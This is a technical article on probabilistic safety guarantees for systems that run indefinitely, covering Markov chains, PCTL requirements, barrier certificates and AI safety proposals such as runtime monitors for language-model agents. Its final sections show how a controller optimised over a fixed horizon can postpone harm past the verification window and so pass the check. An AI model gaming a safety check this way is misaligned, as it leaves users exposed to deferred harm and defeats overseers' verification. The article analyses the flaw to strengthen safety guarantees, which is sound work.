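# Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Systems That Run Indefinitely: Fixed Horizons, Long-Run Rates and Average Reward

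## Markov chains, safety requirements and time horizons

A probabilistic safety guarantee is an upper limit on the probability that a system will cause some specified harm. Engineers use such limits where they cannot rule the harm out, because parts fail, networks lose messages and people near the machine do unexpected things. Each limit must apply to a stated period of time. For a system that does one job and stops, the natural period is the length of the job. A power-grid controller or a software agent left running on a server has no natural end point. The choice of period matters for such systems because the probability of at least one harmful event over an endless run is often exactly one, for careful and careless designs alike. The mathematics behind this is the theory of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on their present state.

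AI safety researchers want such guarantees because testing does not deliver them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, observe that a team hunting for failures in a model can miss serious ones, and that a million safe miles in a self-driving car support an estimate of its failure rate only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. They propose combining a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that outsiders can audit. Ideally the proof shows that the system always meets the specification, and otherwise that the probability of a violation stays below some bound. On their scale of verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10, the top two grades require a sound bound, meaning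 one that the true probability never exceeds. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so any mistake in the model carries over to it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the same programme among its research areas, and parts of it now exist for software agents. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute sound upper bounds on the probability that an agent breaks a security rule when the detectors it relies on sometimes fail. These bounds hold however the failures are correlated.

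### Chains, trajectories and policies

A Markov chain consists of a set of states, a starting state, and, for every pair of states s and t, the probability p(s, t) that the next state is t when the present state is s. For each s, these probabilities add up to one. They do not depend on how the system reached s. A modeller who thinks that history matters can include it in the state, for example by treating "degraded for one day" and "degraded for two days" as different states. Some states are harm states, which the safety requirement forbids.

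A three-state model is enough for most of what follows. It could describe a server that is healthy (Normal), running on its last backup (Degraded) or down (Harm).

| Present state | Next: Normal | Next: Degraded | Next: Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Harm, with repair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm, permanent variant | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the main version, an outage lasts one step and the server comes back as good as new, while in the variant the server never comes back. The first two rows are the same in both versions.

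A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states X₀, X₁, X₂, … produced by one complete run of the chain. The probability that a trajectory begins with a given finite sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities along that sequence. For a chain that starts in Normal, the sequence Normal, Normal, Degraded, Normal has probability 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.89, or about 0.0088. A single infinite trajectory usually has probability zero, so we work with sets of trajectories, such as all those that avoid Harm. The probabilities of the finite sequences uniquely determine the probabilities of such sets. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) bases its definitions on this standard result.

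A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. At each step a controller picks an action, and the transition probabilities depend on both the state and the action. A policy is the controller's rule for picking actions. If the policy depends only on the current state, fixing it turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain. The table above could have arisen this way. Its 0.89 might result from a policy of calling a technician at the first sign of trouble, and a policy of waiting longer would give a different row and so a different chain.

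*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for agents that run on large language models. The monitor estimates transition probabilities from recorded runs. It reduces each moment of a run to a list of yes-or-no facts, treats each list as a state, and counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's example of a household robot, the stove went on in 31 of the 184 recorded transitions out of the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", which gives a probability of about 0.17. Counting alone would give probability zero to any transition that never occurred in the recordings, as if it were impossible, so ProbGuard adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the domain allows. This correction can matter a great deal over an unbounded horizon, for a reason explained below.

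### The safety probability

Write τ for the first step at which the chain is in a harm state, with τ = ∞ if that never happens. The safety probability from a starting state s then comes in two forms, which Tkachev and Abate, in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, write in essentially this way:

- over n steps: uₙ(s) = Pr(τ > n, starting from s)
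- over unbounded time: u(s) = Pr(τ = ∞, starting from s)

The number of steps, finite or unbounded, is the horizon of the requirement.

The finite version is easy to compute one step at a time. With no steps to go, u₀ is 1 in every safe state and 0 in every harm state. For each further step, the value in a safe state is the average of the previous values over the possible next states:

uₙ₊₁(s) = Σₜ p(s, t) · uₙ(t)

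while harm states keep the value 0. In the server model, u₁(Normal) is 1, because Normal has no direct route to Harm, and u₁(Degraded) is 0.99. So u₂(Normal) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999. The missing 0.0001 is the probability of going straight from Normal through Degraded to Harm.

A longer horizon can only lower the safety probability, so uₙ falls towards its limit u as n grows. This limit satisfies u(s) = Σₜ p(s, t) · u(t), but solving the equation directly is not enough to find it, because u = 0 everywhere is always a solution and other functions sometimes are too. The true safety probability is the largest solution that never exceeds one. Tkachev and Abate trace this ambiguity to absorbing sets, regions that the process cannot leave once inside.

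Both definitions depend only on what happens up to the first entry into harm. The repairable server and the permanent variant therefore have the same safety probability at every horizon. Distinguishing a one-step outage from a permanent one requires another quantity.

Specific proposals in guaranteed safe AI mostly use finite horizons. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that errs with probability at most ε at each step. A policy with a proof of safety over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is about 0.37 for ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, and it goes to zero as n grows, so it gives no assurance over an unbounded horizon. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2024) likewise set the goal of training policies with "finite-horizon safety guarantees". That goal belonged to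 the programme's machine-learning strand, which ARIA (2025) has since dropped in favour of a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance.

### Stating the requirement in PCTL

In 1994, Hansson and Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for requirements on Markov chains. Dalrymple and colleagues name it as one way to write a safety specification. Katoen (2018) defines PCTL in a lecture from *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, using two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a state, and a path formula is true or false of a whole trajectory.

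The main path formulas use the operator "until", written U. A trajectory satisfies A U≤n B if it reaches a state where B holds within n steps and A holds in every state before that. The unbounded version, A U B, has no deadline, but B must come true after finitely many steps. One of Katoen's examples is ¬illegal U≤137 goal, where ¬ means "not". A trajectory satisfies this formula if the system reaches its goal within 137 steps and does nothing illegal on the way.

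A probability threshold turns a path formula into a state formula. P≥0.99 [φ] is true in state s if the trajectories from s that satisfy φ have total probability at least 0.99. A system satisfies the formula if its starting state does.

"Harm happens eventually" is then true U harm, since the condition "true" places no demand on the states before. Safety is the opposite event, for which the usual symbol is G, "globally". A requirement of 99% safety over a thousand steps is

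P≥0.99 [ G≤1000 ¬harm ], or equivalently P≤0.01 [ true U≤1000 harm ]

and the same requirement over unbounded time is

P≥0.99 [ G ¬harm ], or equivalently P≤0.01 [ true U harm ].

In the earlier notation, the first pair holds in s exactly when u₁₀₀₀(s) ≥ 0.99, and the second exactly when u(s) ≥ 0.99.

A system either meets the requirement or fails it, so a system with safety probability 0.9899 fails, as does one with 0.2. The query P=? [ G ¬harm ] returns the probability itself. ProbGuard evaluates this query while an agent runs, computing the probability of staying safe from the current state, and intervenes when the value drops below a threshold. The query has no deadline, which is reasonable for a car journey that ends at a destination or in a collision, but much less so for an agent with no final state.

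There is no computational reason to avoid the unbounded form, at least for finite chains. Checking a formula bounded by n steps takes n matrix-vector multiplications. To check an unbounded formula, Katoen's algorithm searches the graph of possible transitions for the states where the probability is 0 or 1, then solves a system of linear equations for the rest. When n is very large, checking the unbounded formula can take less computation. The unbounded form is harder to compute with a continuum of states, because the approximation errors of the finite-horizon methods that Tkachev and Abate review grow in proportion to the horizon.

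Over an infinite horizon, it also matters whether the threshold is strict. Katoen and colleagues consider a chain that at each step stays put with probability 0.2, moves to a state b with probability 0.4, or moves to a dead end with probability 0.4. It eventually reaches b with probability 0.5, but the probability of reaching b within any finite number of steps is below 0.5. The chain therefore violates the requirement "less than 0.5", yet the violation can't be detected from any finite stretch of its behaviour. This can't happen with "at most 0.5", because a chain that eventually exceeds the limit must exceed it at some finite horizon. Katoen and colleagues therefore classify "at most 0.5" as a safety property, but not "less than 0.5". For the server, any breach of P≤0.01 [ true U harm ] is also a breach of the bounded version for some n.

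### Almost surely, and where a chain ends up

An event happens almost surely if its probability is one. Over an infinite horizon this is weaker than certainty. Someone who tosses a fair coin forever will almost surely see heads, even though an endless run of tails is possible.

The events that happen almost surely in a chain depend on which states it can get stuck among. A state s is absorbing if the chain never leaves it, meaning p(s, s) = 1. A closed group, technically called a "bottom strongly connected component", generalises this to several states. The chain can travel from any member to any other but cannot leave the group. A state is recurrent if a chain that starts there almost surely returns, and transient if the chain has a positive probability of never returning. In a finite chain the recurrent states are exactly the members of the closed groups.

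A finite chain almost surely ends up in a closed group and then visits every state in it infinitely often. Katoen proves this central result in an earlier lecture of the same course. With finitely many states and infinitely many steps, the chain must visit some state infinitely often. If it can reach another state t from there, each visit gives it the same positive probability of going on to t, whatever happened before, so it almost surely reaches t infinitely often. The states that the chain keeps visiting therefore include every state it can reach from them, which means that they have no exit.

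That argument uses only the fact that the transition probabilities are positive, not how large they are. As Katoen stresses, whether a finite chain almost surely does something depends only on which transitions are possible. In an infinite chain, the size of the probabilities can also matter. For example, a walker on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on might step away from zero with probability q and towards it otherwise. The walker almost surely reaches zero if q is at most one half, but has a positive probability of never reaching it if q is larger.

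Over an unbounded horizon, almost-sure conclusions about a finite model depend only on which transitions have nonzero probability. Reducing a transition's probability from one half to one in a billion leaves these conclusions unchanged, but reducing it to zero may reverse them. Adding Wang and colleagues' small constant to a transition that was never observed can therefore open an exit from a group of states that had looked closed, and can raise the probability of eventual harm from zero to one.

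In the server with repair, all three states form a single closed group. Every state is recurrent, including Harm, and the natural measure is the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the server spends in each state. In the permanent variant, Harm is absorbing and forms a closed group on its own, while Normal and Degraded are transient. Normal and Degraded don't form a closed group by themselves in either version, because the server can move from Degraded to Harm with probability 0.01. That transition is enough to make eventual failure almost sure.

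## Why the probability of eventual harm is often one

Suppose that at every step a system causes harm with the same probability p, given that it has caused none so far. Reliability engineers call this conditional probability the hazard. The system gets through one step without harm with probability 1 − p, and through n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

Pr(harm within n steps) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For any p above zero, this probability tends to one as n grows. The table compares two systems, one a million times more hazardous than the other.

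| Steps | Probability of harm, p = 10⁻³ | Probability of harm, p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million | above 0.999999 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | above 0.999999 | 0.632 |
| Unbounded | 1 | 1 |

The probability of harm reaches one half after about 0.693/p steps, which is 693 steps for the first system and 693 million for the second. If a step takes one second, that is under 12 minutes for the first and 22 years for the second. Over unbounded time, the probability of harm is one for both systems.

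### Finite chains

Most hazards vary with the state of the system. The server from the previous section has a hazard of zero in Normal and 0.01 in Degraded, so the formula above doesn't apply to it directly. More generally, in a finite chain, the probability of never entering harm equals the probability of reaching a closed group of states that contains no harm state, without entering harm first.

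The proof uses Katoen's theorem that, with probability one, a trajectory of a finite chain ends up in a closed group of states and visits all of them. If the trajectory never enters harm, that group contains no harm state, and the trajectory reached it without harm. Conversely, a trajectory that reaches a harmless closed group without harm on the way can never leave, so it is safe forever. The two events therefore differ only by a set of trajectories with total probability zero, so they have the same probability.

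In both versions of the server, the only closed group contains Harm, so the probability of never failing is zero.

Katoen also gives a test for whether eventual harm has probability one, using only the graph of possible transitions. The test treats every harm state as absorbing. Harm then has probability one from a state s exactly when every state reachable from s can reach a harm state. Two backward searches through the graph check this condition in time proportional to the size of the chain.

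Tkachev and Abate bound how quickly the safety probability falls. If no state has a better chance than ρ of surviving m steps, then each further block of m steps multiplies the chance of survival by at most ρ. The chance of surviving n steps is therefore at most ρ raised to the number of complete blocks. For the server, m = 2 and ρ = 0.9999, the two-step safety probability from Normal. The bound implies at least a 50% chance of an outage within about 13,900 steps. The exact recursion from Normal shows that the chance reaches 50% after about 6,300.

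### Continuous states and unbounded noise

Positions, temperatures and voltages vary continuously, and a process with such states may never visit the same state twice, so the proof above breaks down. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, study systems of the form

x[k+1] = F(x[k]) + v[k],

where F is a continuous function that gives the next state in the absence of noise, and v[k] is an independent random disturbance. They certify safety over finite horizons only. In their view this is no real limitation, because if the noise has unbounded support, meaning that arbitrarily large disturbances are possible, the probability of entering any unsafe region over an unbounded horizon is "trivially 1".

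The claim is correct when harm means leaving a closed and bounded safe region. Since F is continuous, the points F(x) for safe x also form a bounded set, so some distance D is larger than the distance from any of these points to any safe state. A disturbance larger than D moves the system out of the safe region from any safe state. Let c be the probability of such a disturbance. It is positive because the noise is unbounded, and it is the same at every step if the noise distribution never changes. The probability of staying in the safe region for n steps is then at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

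The wording "any unsafe region" is too broad. Disturbances that only push upwards will carry a drifting object out of every bounded region, but never into an unsafe region below its starting point. Reaching every region requires full support, which means that every open set of disturbances has positive probability, as with Gaussian noise. Even full support does not guarantee this in the paper's setting, where the process stops as soon as it leaves a bounded state space, because it may stop outside that space without having entered the designated unsafe region. The paper's formal definition of safety avoids this problem by counting every departure from the safe set as a failure.

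Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, make the broader claim that, over an infinite horizon, either the safe region contains a sub-region that the system never leaves or the safety probability is zero. Tkachev and Abate prove a version of this for closed and bounded safe regions when the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state. They consider the set of states from which survival for n steps is certain, which shrinks as n grows. If none of these sets is empty, then, because the region is closed and bounded, they have some states in common, and those states form a closed safe set. Otherwise, the sets are empty from some finite m onwards. The system then has a chance of failing within m steps from every state, so the best m-step survival probability is some ρ below one, and the survival probability decays with each block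 of m steps, as it did for the server. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, obtain a related result for disturbances whose range is known but whose distribution is not.

Two systems can both fail with probability one over an unbounded horizon yet stay safe for very different lengths of time, as an example from Laurenti and Lahijanian shows. In the first system, a point on a line moves at each step by Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the safe region runs from −1 to 1. Starting from the centre, the point leaves this region after a little over a hundred steps on average. The second system adds a controller that returns the point to the centre before each disturbance, so failure requires a single disturbance of at least ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³.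 At one step per second, the probability that this system has failed reaches one half after roughly a hundred thousand times the age of the universe.

If the modeller instead cuts the noise off at nine standard deviations, the controlled system stays safe forever with probability one. Without the cutoff, that probability is zero, even though no feasible amount of data could tell the two noise models apart. Engineers often choose Gaussian noise because it is convenient and fits the bulk of the data, so a conclusion that depends entirely on its extreme tail deserves little weight, whether it is that the system is safe or that it is unsafe.

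The argument also assumes that time moves in discrete steps, during which the controller can't react. In continuous time, a corrective push can keep a noisy system safe with probability one if it grows without limit, and fast enough, near the boundary. According to *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023), a push that grows like 1/√h, where h measures the distance to the boundary, still leaves a positive probability of exit when the noise is constant. Growth at about the rate 1/h is enough. No physical motor can push without limit, so this exception is mainly theoretical.

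### When eventual harm is not certain

The simplest exception is a system with a closed safe set, which is a set of safe states that the system cannot leave. Suppose the server's operator sometimes retires a degraded machine permanently. From Degraded, the next state is now Normal with probability 0.80, Degraded with 0.10, Retired with 0.09 and Harm with 0.01. Retired is safe and absorbing. The server keeps returning to Degraded until it moves to Retired or Harm, and Retired is nine times as likely. The probability that the server stays safe over unbounded time is therefore 0.9. This is entirely the probability of being retired, since the probability of staying in service forever without an outage is still zero.

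A very small error in a model's one-step probabilities can change the probability of staying safe forever from one to zero. Tkachev and Abate show this with a process that has a closed safe set, inside which it survives forever with probability one. They alter the process so that at each step, with probability δ, it makes a random jump that sometimes lands outside the safe region, and otherwise it moves as before. For every δ above zero, the probability of surviving forever is then zero from every starting state.

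Harm can also be avoidable without any closed safe set, if the system keeps moving further from danger. Take a walk on the whole numbers that goes up one level with probability 2/3 and down one with probability 1/3, with harm at zero. The height might stand for the cash reserves of an insurer. Let r be the probability of ever getting one level below the present height. Either the walk steps down at once, or it steps up and then has to come down two levels, which has probability r². Hence

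r = 1/3 + (2/3)r²,

which has the solutions 1/2 and 1. The walk rises by a third of a level per step on average, so it eventually leaves every height behind for good, which rules out r = 1. From height 10 it has to descend ten levels, and the probability of ever reaching zero is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

The walk can reach zero from every height, so it has no closed safe set, yet it survives forever with probability 1023/1024. This contradicts Laurenti and Lahijanian's dichotomy as stated, because they don't require the safe region to be bounded. A walk with Gaussian steps and a positive average step is a similar counterexample, so unbounded noise doesn't make failure certain here either. Unlimited room to rise protects the walk. If it can't rise above height 20, the chain is finite and ruin is certain again, although it takes about 6.3 million steps on average from height 10. An insurer that pays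 out all its profits above a fixed reserve is in this position.

A third exception is a hazard that shrinks over time, perhaps because the operators keep finding and repairing faults. Suppose the hazard at step t is 1/t², starting from t = 2. The probability of surviving through step T is the product

(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) ⋯ (1 − 1/T²).

Each factor equals (t − 1)(t + 1)/t², so most terms in the product cancel, leaving (T + 1)/(2T). This tends to 1/2 as T grows.

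As long as every hazard is below one, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the infinite sum of the hazards is finite. A hazard can tend to zero too slowly to meet this condition. With a hazard of 1/t from step 2 onward, the probability of surviving through step T is 1/T, so harm is eventually certain. Any constant background hazard also makes the sum infinite. If a system's hazard falls as 1/t² except for an irreducible risk of 10⁻⁹ per step, that risk becomes the larger term after about 32,000 steps and eventually makes harm certain. A claim that a system is improving fast enough to be safe forever is therefore also a claim that its hazard has no positive lower bound.

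### Cosmic rays and learning agents

Michael Cohen raised the question of such a floor for learning agents in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. Cohen had earlier proved, under certain assumptions, that a particular agent was "benign" in the limit with probability one, and wanted to know whether a proof could cover an agent's whole lifetime. Even if an agent correctly learns what humans value from its observations, some finite sequence of observations would presumably convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and with some tiny positive probability they will flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence. So no proof can show that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability one.

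Cohen thinks the argument does not rule out safety in the limit. Over a long run, the observed frequency of flipped bits settles at its true, very low value, which a competent learner should be able to handle. Cohen was willing to accept the cosmic-ray risk itself. The open question was which formal goal stronger than safety in the limit designers should aim for.

In the discussion that followed, Cohen confirmed that "not safe with probability 1" meant only that harm has some positive probability, not that the agent will certainly do harm. The argument does not establish certain harm, which would require the chance of a fatal pattern of bit flips to recur without shrinking too fast. One commenter gave two reasons to doubt that it would. The universe has only a finite time in which to flip the bits, and as the agent gathers more data, it should take more false data to change its mind. If the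 number of flips required grows in proportion to the agent's experience, and flips are independent, the hazard falls exponentially and its sum over time is finite. This reply works for corrupted observations but less well for flips in the part of memory that holds the agent's goals or program, where more experience need not bring more protection.

Other commenters proposed stronger goals. One pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent defers to a human adviser whenever it isn't confident that an action is safe. If the adviser never falls into a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, the agent's expected utility is close to optimal when the agent gives heavy weight to the distant future. An extension allows the adviser a small probability of disaster. These guarantees concern expected discounted utility, so they limit the harm that can occur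 within the period the discounting gives weight to, but not the probability that harm ever occurs.

Another commenter suggested aiming for a bound of the form "by time T, the agent is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ", with δ falling as T grows. This is more useful than a statement about the limit alone because it covers specific times. But to cover a whole lifetime, the failure probabilities at successive times would have to add up to less than one, which is the same kind of condition as for shrinking hazards.

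For some learners, a goal defined in the limit leads to disaster or helplessness. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any environment they consider possible. To guarantee this, they have to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever. So the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The second outcome need not be bad, since a chess program never had that ability. But an agent in the open world that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost the ability to do much else.

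### Thresholds, rankings and baselines

When eventual harm is certain for every available system, a limit on its probability over unlimited time stops being useful. No system would meet a limit of 1%, or even 99%. ARIA's 2024 call for proposals for Dalrymple's programme defines correctness as a probability of harm "bounded by a societal risk criterion", with no time period. Read literally, this definition would rule out both systems in the first table of this section. ARIA also asks for a language that can compare probabilities at different points in time, so adding a time horizon to the definition should be easy.

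If every policy has a safety probability of zero, that probability also cannot be used to rank policies. Every policy maximises it, including one that causes harm at the first step, so this objective alone gives an optimiser no basis for choosing a cautious policy.

Ranking systems by their probability of never causing harm sometimes favors the one that almost anyone would consider more dangerous. Suppose system A has a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down safely for good at its first step, and otherwise causes harm at once. System B runs forever with a hazard of 10⁻⁹ per step. Over unbounded time, A's probability of staying safe is one in a million and B's is zero, so A ranks as the safer system.

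ARIA's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's programme thesis gives, as an example of a specification, an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This comparison is sensible because a grid controller should not be blamed for blackouts that would have happened anyway. But it may not avoid the problem over an unbounded horizon, since the probability of harm may tend to one both with and without the system, and the difference between the two probabilities then tends to zero.

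Suppose the hazard per step is 10⁻³ with the system and 10⁻⁹ without it. After 14,000 steps, the system has raised the probability of harm by more than 0.9999. After ten billion steps the increase is only about 0.00005, because harm would almost certainly have happened anyway, and it tends to zero as the horizon grows. A rule that the system may add at most one percentage point to the probability of harm would therefore accept this system at every horizon beyond about 4.6 billion steps. Over a long enough horizon, a limit relative to the baseline accepts good and bad systems alike, which is more dangerous than rejecting them all, as an absolute limit does.

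The comparison remains informative if it is based on which cause produces harm first. If the system has a small constant hazard p and its surroundings have an independent small constant hazard q, the system causes the first harm with probability close to p/(p + q), even over unbounded time. With q = 10⁻⁹, this probability is one half for a system with p = 10⁻⁹ and 0.999999 for one with p = 10⁻³. Using this measure requires being able to attribute each harm to its cause. The measure also doesn't reflect how soon the harm comes, since multiplying both hazards by a thousand leaves it unchanged.

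## Stating the requirement over a fixed horizon

Eventual harm is often certain if a system runs indefinitely. A requirement that covers a limited period avoids this problem, and many systems have a natural period. A delivery robot finishes its round, and a hospital inspects an infusion pump every year and replaces it after ten. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, gives autonomous navigation and robotic task execution as examples where a system must stay safe for a finite operating period. Anything that happens after the period ends is either irrelevant or covered by the next assessment.

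The probability of harm over a fixed period also distinguishes good systems from bad ones. The server from the earlier sections has an outage within 1,000 steps with probability 0.104, so an operator with a thousand such servers should expect about 104 to fail in that time. A technician who prevented nine in ten of the outages that follow from Degraded would cut this probability to about 0.011, whereas the probability of an outage over unbounded time is one with or without the technician.

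### Backward recursion

For a finite chain, the recursion given earlier for uₙ gives these probabilities. The probability of harm within n steps from state s is vₙ(s) = 1 − uₙ(s). It follows the same recursion, except that harm states keep the value 1 instead of 0. The calculation starts at the end of the period, with no steps left, and works backwards. For the server starting in Normal, the probability of harm is about 0.10 within 1,000 steps, 0.67 within 10,000 and 0.99998 within 100,000.

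If a controller chooses the actions, each step of the recursion uses the action with the lowest resulting probability:

vₙ₊₁(s) = minₐ Σₜ pₐ(s, t) · vₙ(t),

where pₐ gives the transition probabilities under action a. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove, under some continuity conditions, that no policy does better than this, even if it uses the whole history or chooses at random. The best action can depend on n, the number of steps left. This turns out to be a weakness of the approach.

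With continuous states there are infinitely many values to compute. One remedy is to divide the safe region into cells and run the recursion on them, using the worst transition probabilities within each cell. The result approaches the true value as the cells shrink, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate bounds the probability of harm without running the recursion. It is a function B on the states with three properties:

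- B is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every harm state.
- B is at most η in the starting state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B at the next step exceeds its present value by at most c.

The probability of harm within N steps is then at most η + cN. To prove this, we stop the process as soon as it enters harm. The expected value of B is at most η at the start and rises by at most c per step, so after N steps it is at most η + cN. Since B is at least 1 on the runs that have entered harm and never negative on the others, its expected value is at least the probability of harm.

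With η = 0.01 and c = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.011 after 1,000 steps. It reaches 1 after 990,000 steps, or eleven and a half days at one step per second, and gives no information beyond that.

A certificate with c set to zero would give a bound for all time, but often none exists. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) cites a result of Harold Kushner's that rules out such certificates on any bounded set where the noise never vanishes. Allowing B to grow a little at each step makes a certificate possible, but the bound then gets worse with time.

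For the server, we can set B to 0 in Normal, 1/91 in Degraded and 1 in Harm. From Normal, the expected increase is 0.01 × 1/91 = 1/9100. From Degraded, it is 0.10 × 1/91 + 0.01 − 1/91, which is also 1/9100. So the probability of an outage within N steps is at most N/9100. This bound is close to the true probability at 1,000 steps, but it is useless at 10,000 because it exceeds 1.

Santoyo and colleagues use a stricter condition, also due to Kushner, that gives a better bound. In discrete time, one version requires the expected increase in B to be at most c(1 − B), so the permitted increase shrinks as B approaches 1. The probability of harm within N steps is then at most 1 − (1 − η)(1 − c)ᴺ, which never exceeds one. The server's certificate meets this condition with c = 0.0001099 after a tiny adjustment to its value in Degraded, and the bound is almost exact.

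| Steps | Exact probability of harm | Bound η + cN | Bound 1 − (1 − η)(1 − c)ᴺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1040 | 0.1099 | 0.1041 |
| 10,000 | 0.6668 | above 1 | 0.6668 |
| 100,000 | 0.99998 | above 1 | 0.99998 |

Certificates for continuous systems are usually much looser. Laurenti and Lahijanian again use the example of a point that moves at random between −1 and 1 with standard deviation 0.1. If it starts within 0.25 of the centre, its probability of leaving within ten steps is at most 0.0116. A fine grid gives a bound of 0.025. The best polynomial certificate gives 0.161, and raising the polynomial's degree from 12 to 16 does not help. The certificate is loose mainly because a single constant c has to cover every safe state, including those at the edge, where the point rarely is.

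### Refinements since 2025

Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, found that the standard method restricts two constants, α and β, unnecessarily. The method requires the expected next value of B to be at most B/α + β in every safe state, and it allows only certain combinations of α and β so that the proof also works in harm states. Chen and colleagues replace the limits on these combinations with a direct check that the final bound is at least one in every harm state.

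They test this on a system that multiplies its state by a random factor at each step, over 50 steps. The exact probability of harm is 0.2321. The best bound improves only from 0.5903 to 0.5891, but the new method is much less sensitive to α, which the user has to fix in advance. At α = 1.01, it lowers the bound from 0.7428 to 0.5915. In their second example, the new bounds are no better than the best existing ones.

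A failed search for a certificate doesn't show that a system is unsafe, since a better function might exist. Showing that a system breaks its requirement requires an upper bound on the probability that it stays safe. An earlier method, in *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024), needs a bounded function, which excludes all non-constant polynomials when the state space is unbounded. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*. For a random walk over ten steps on an unbounded safe region, they prove that the probability of staying safe is at most 0.5141, compared with 0.4794 in simulation. For a population model over 50 steps, their upper bound is 0.8202, compared with 0.9445 from the earlier method and 0.8141 in simulation.

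Xue's 2026 result goes further for systems in continuous time. A polynomial certificate exists if the safe region is bounded with a smooth boundary, noise acts in every direction, and the probability of harm is strictly below the required limit from every permitted starting state. If the system's equations are also polynomial, then under standard algebraic conditions a computer search through increasing degrees will eventually find one. A search that has failed up to degree ten does not rule out a certificate of higher degree.

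All of these results are for a chosen horizon. Better certificates bring the bound closer to the true probability of harm, but that probability keeps rising as the horizon gets longer.

### Harm after the last step

The choice of horizon is often arbitrary, but it can determine whether a system meets the requirement. If the probability of harm must be at most 10%, the same server passes at every horizon up to 959 steps and fails at every longer one. An operator who wants a pass can shorten the period, or replace the server every 900 steps and assess each replacement separately. Replacement does little for the users here, because a server that has run for 900 steps is nearly as good as a new one. The probability of at least one outage in 10,000 steps is about two thirds with or without replacement.

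The difficulty remains even if a guarantee is proved for every finite horizon. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) defines a kind of stability for systems with unbounded noise, such as a two-legged robot on uneven ground. For any number of steps and any permitted probability of failure, there must be limits that the state exceeds with at most that probability over those steps. The limits may depend on the number of steps, so they can widen without end as the horizon grows.

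A controller that minimises the probability of harm over a fixed period may also delay harm until just after the period ends. Suppose the server's controller has two options in Degraded. It can repair the fault, which leads to Normal with probability 0.99 and to Harm with probability 0.01. Or it can apply a patch, which keeps the server running without trouble for exactly 100 steps and which nobody can remove early. After those 100 steps, the server moves to Harm with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to Normal. From Normal, faults still arise with probability 0.01 per step. The probability of harm within 1,000 steps must be at most 0.09.

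A controller that repairs every fault has a 0.094 probability of harm and fails the requirement. Backward recursion finds a policy that meets it: repair faults while more than 100 steps remain, and patch them after that. The patches can't cause an outage until the period is over, so the probability of harm falls to 0.085. But if the system reaches step 1,000 without an outage, there is a 0.63 probability that it has a patch waiting to expire. Over 1,100 steps, the probability of harm is about 0.38, even if the controller goes back to repairing every fault after step 1,000, compared with 0.10 for the controller that always repairs.

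Any method that finds the true minimum over 1,000 steps will produce this outcome, even if nobody intends it. Ending the period at a random time, which is equivalent to discounting, would remove the sharp cutoff but still give little weight to harm far in the future.

### Repeating the window

The natural response is to apply the requirement at every moment of the run, so that it always covers the next H steps rather than only steps 0 to H. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) and *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) both use conditions of this type. They also allow the window to shrink towards a fixed end, but that version leaves the incentive to postpone harm in place.

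Even a moving window fails if it constrains only the controller's predictions at the moment it acts. A controller that always minimised harm over the next 100 steps would patch every fault, because a new patch is safe for that long. Half of all faults would then end in an outage, instead of one in a hundred. To exclude this policy, the requirement must hold in every state the system can reach, including the one where a patch is about to expire.

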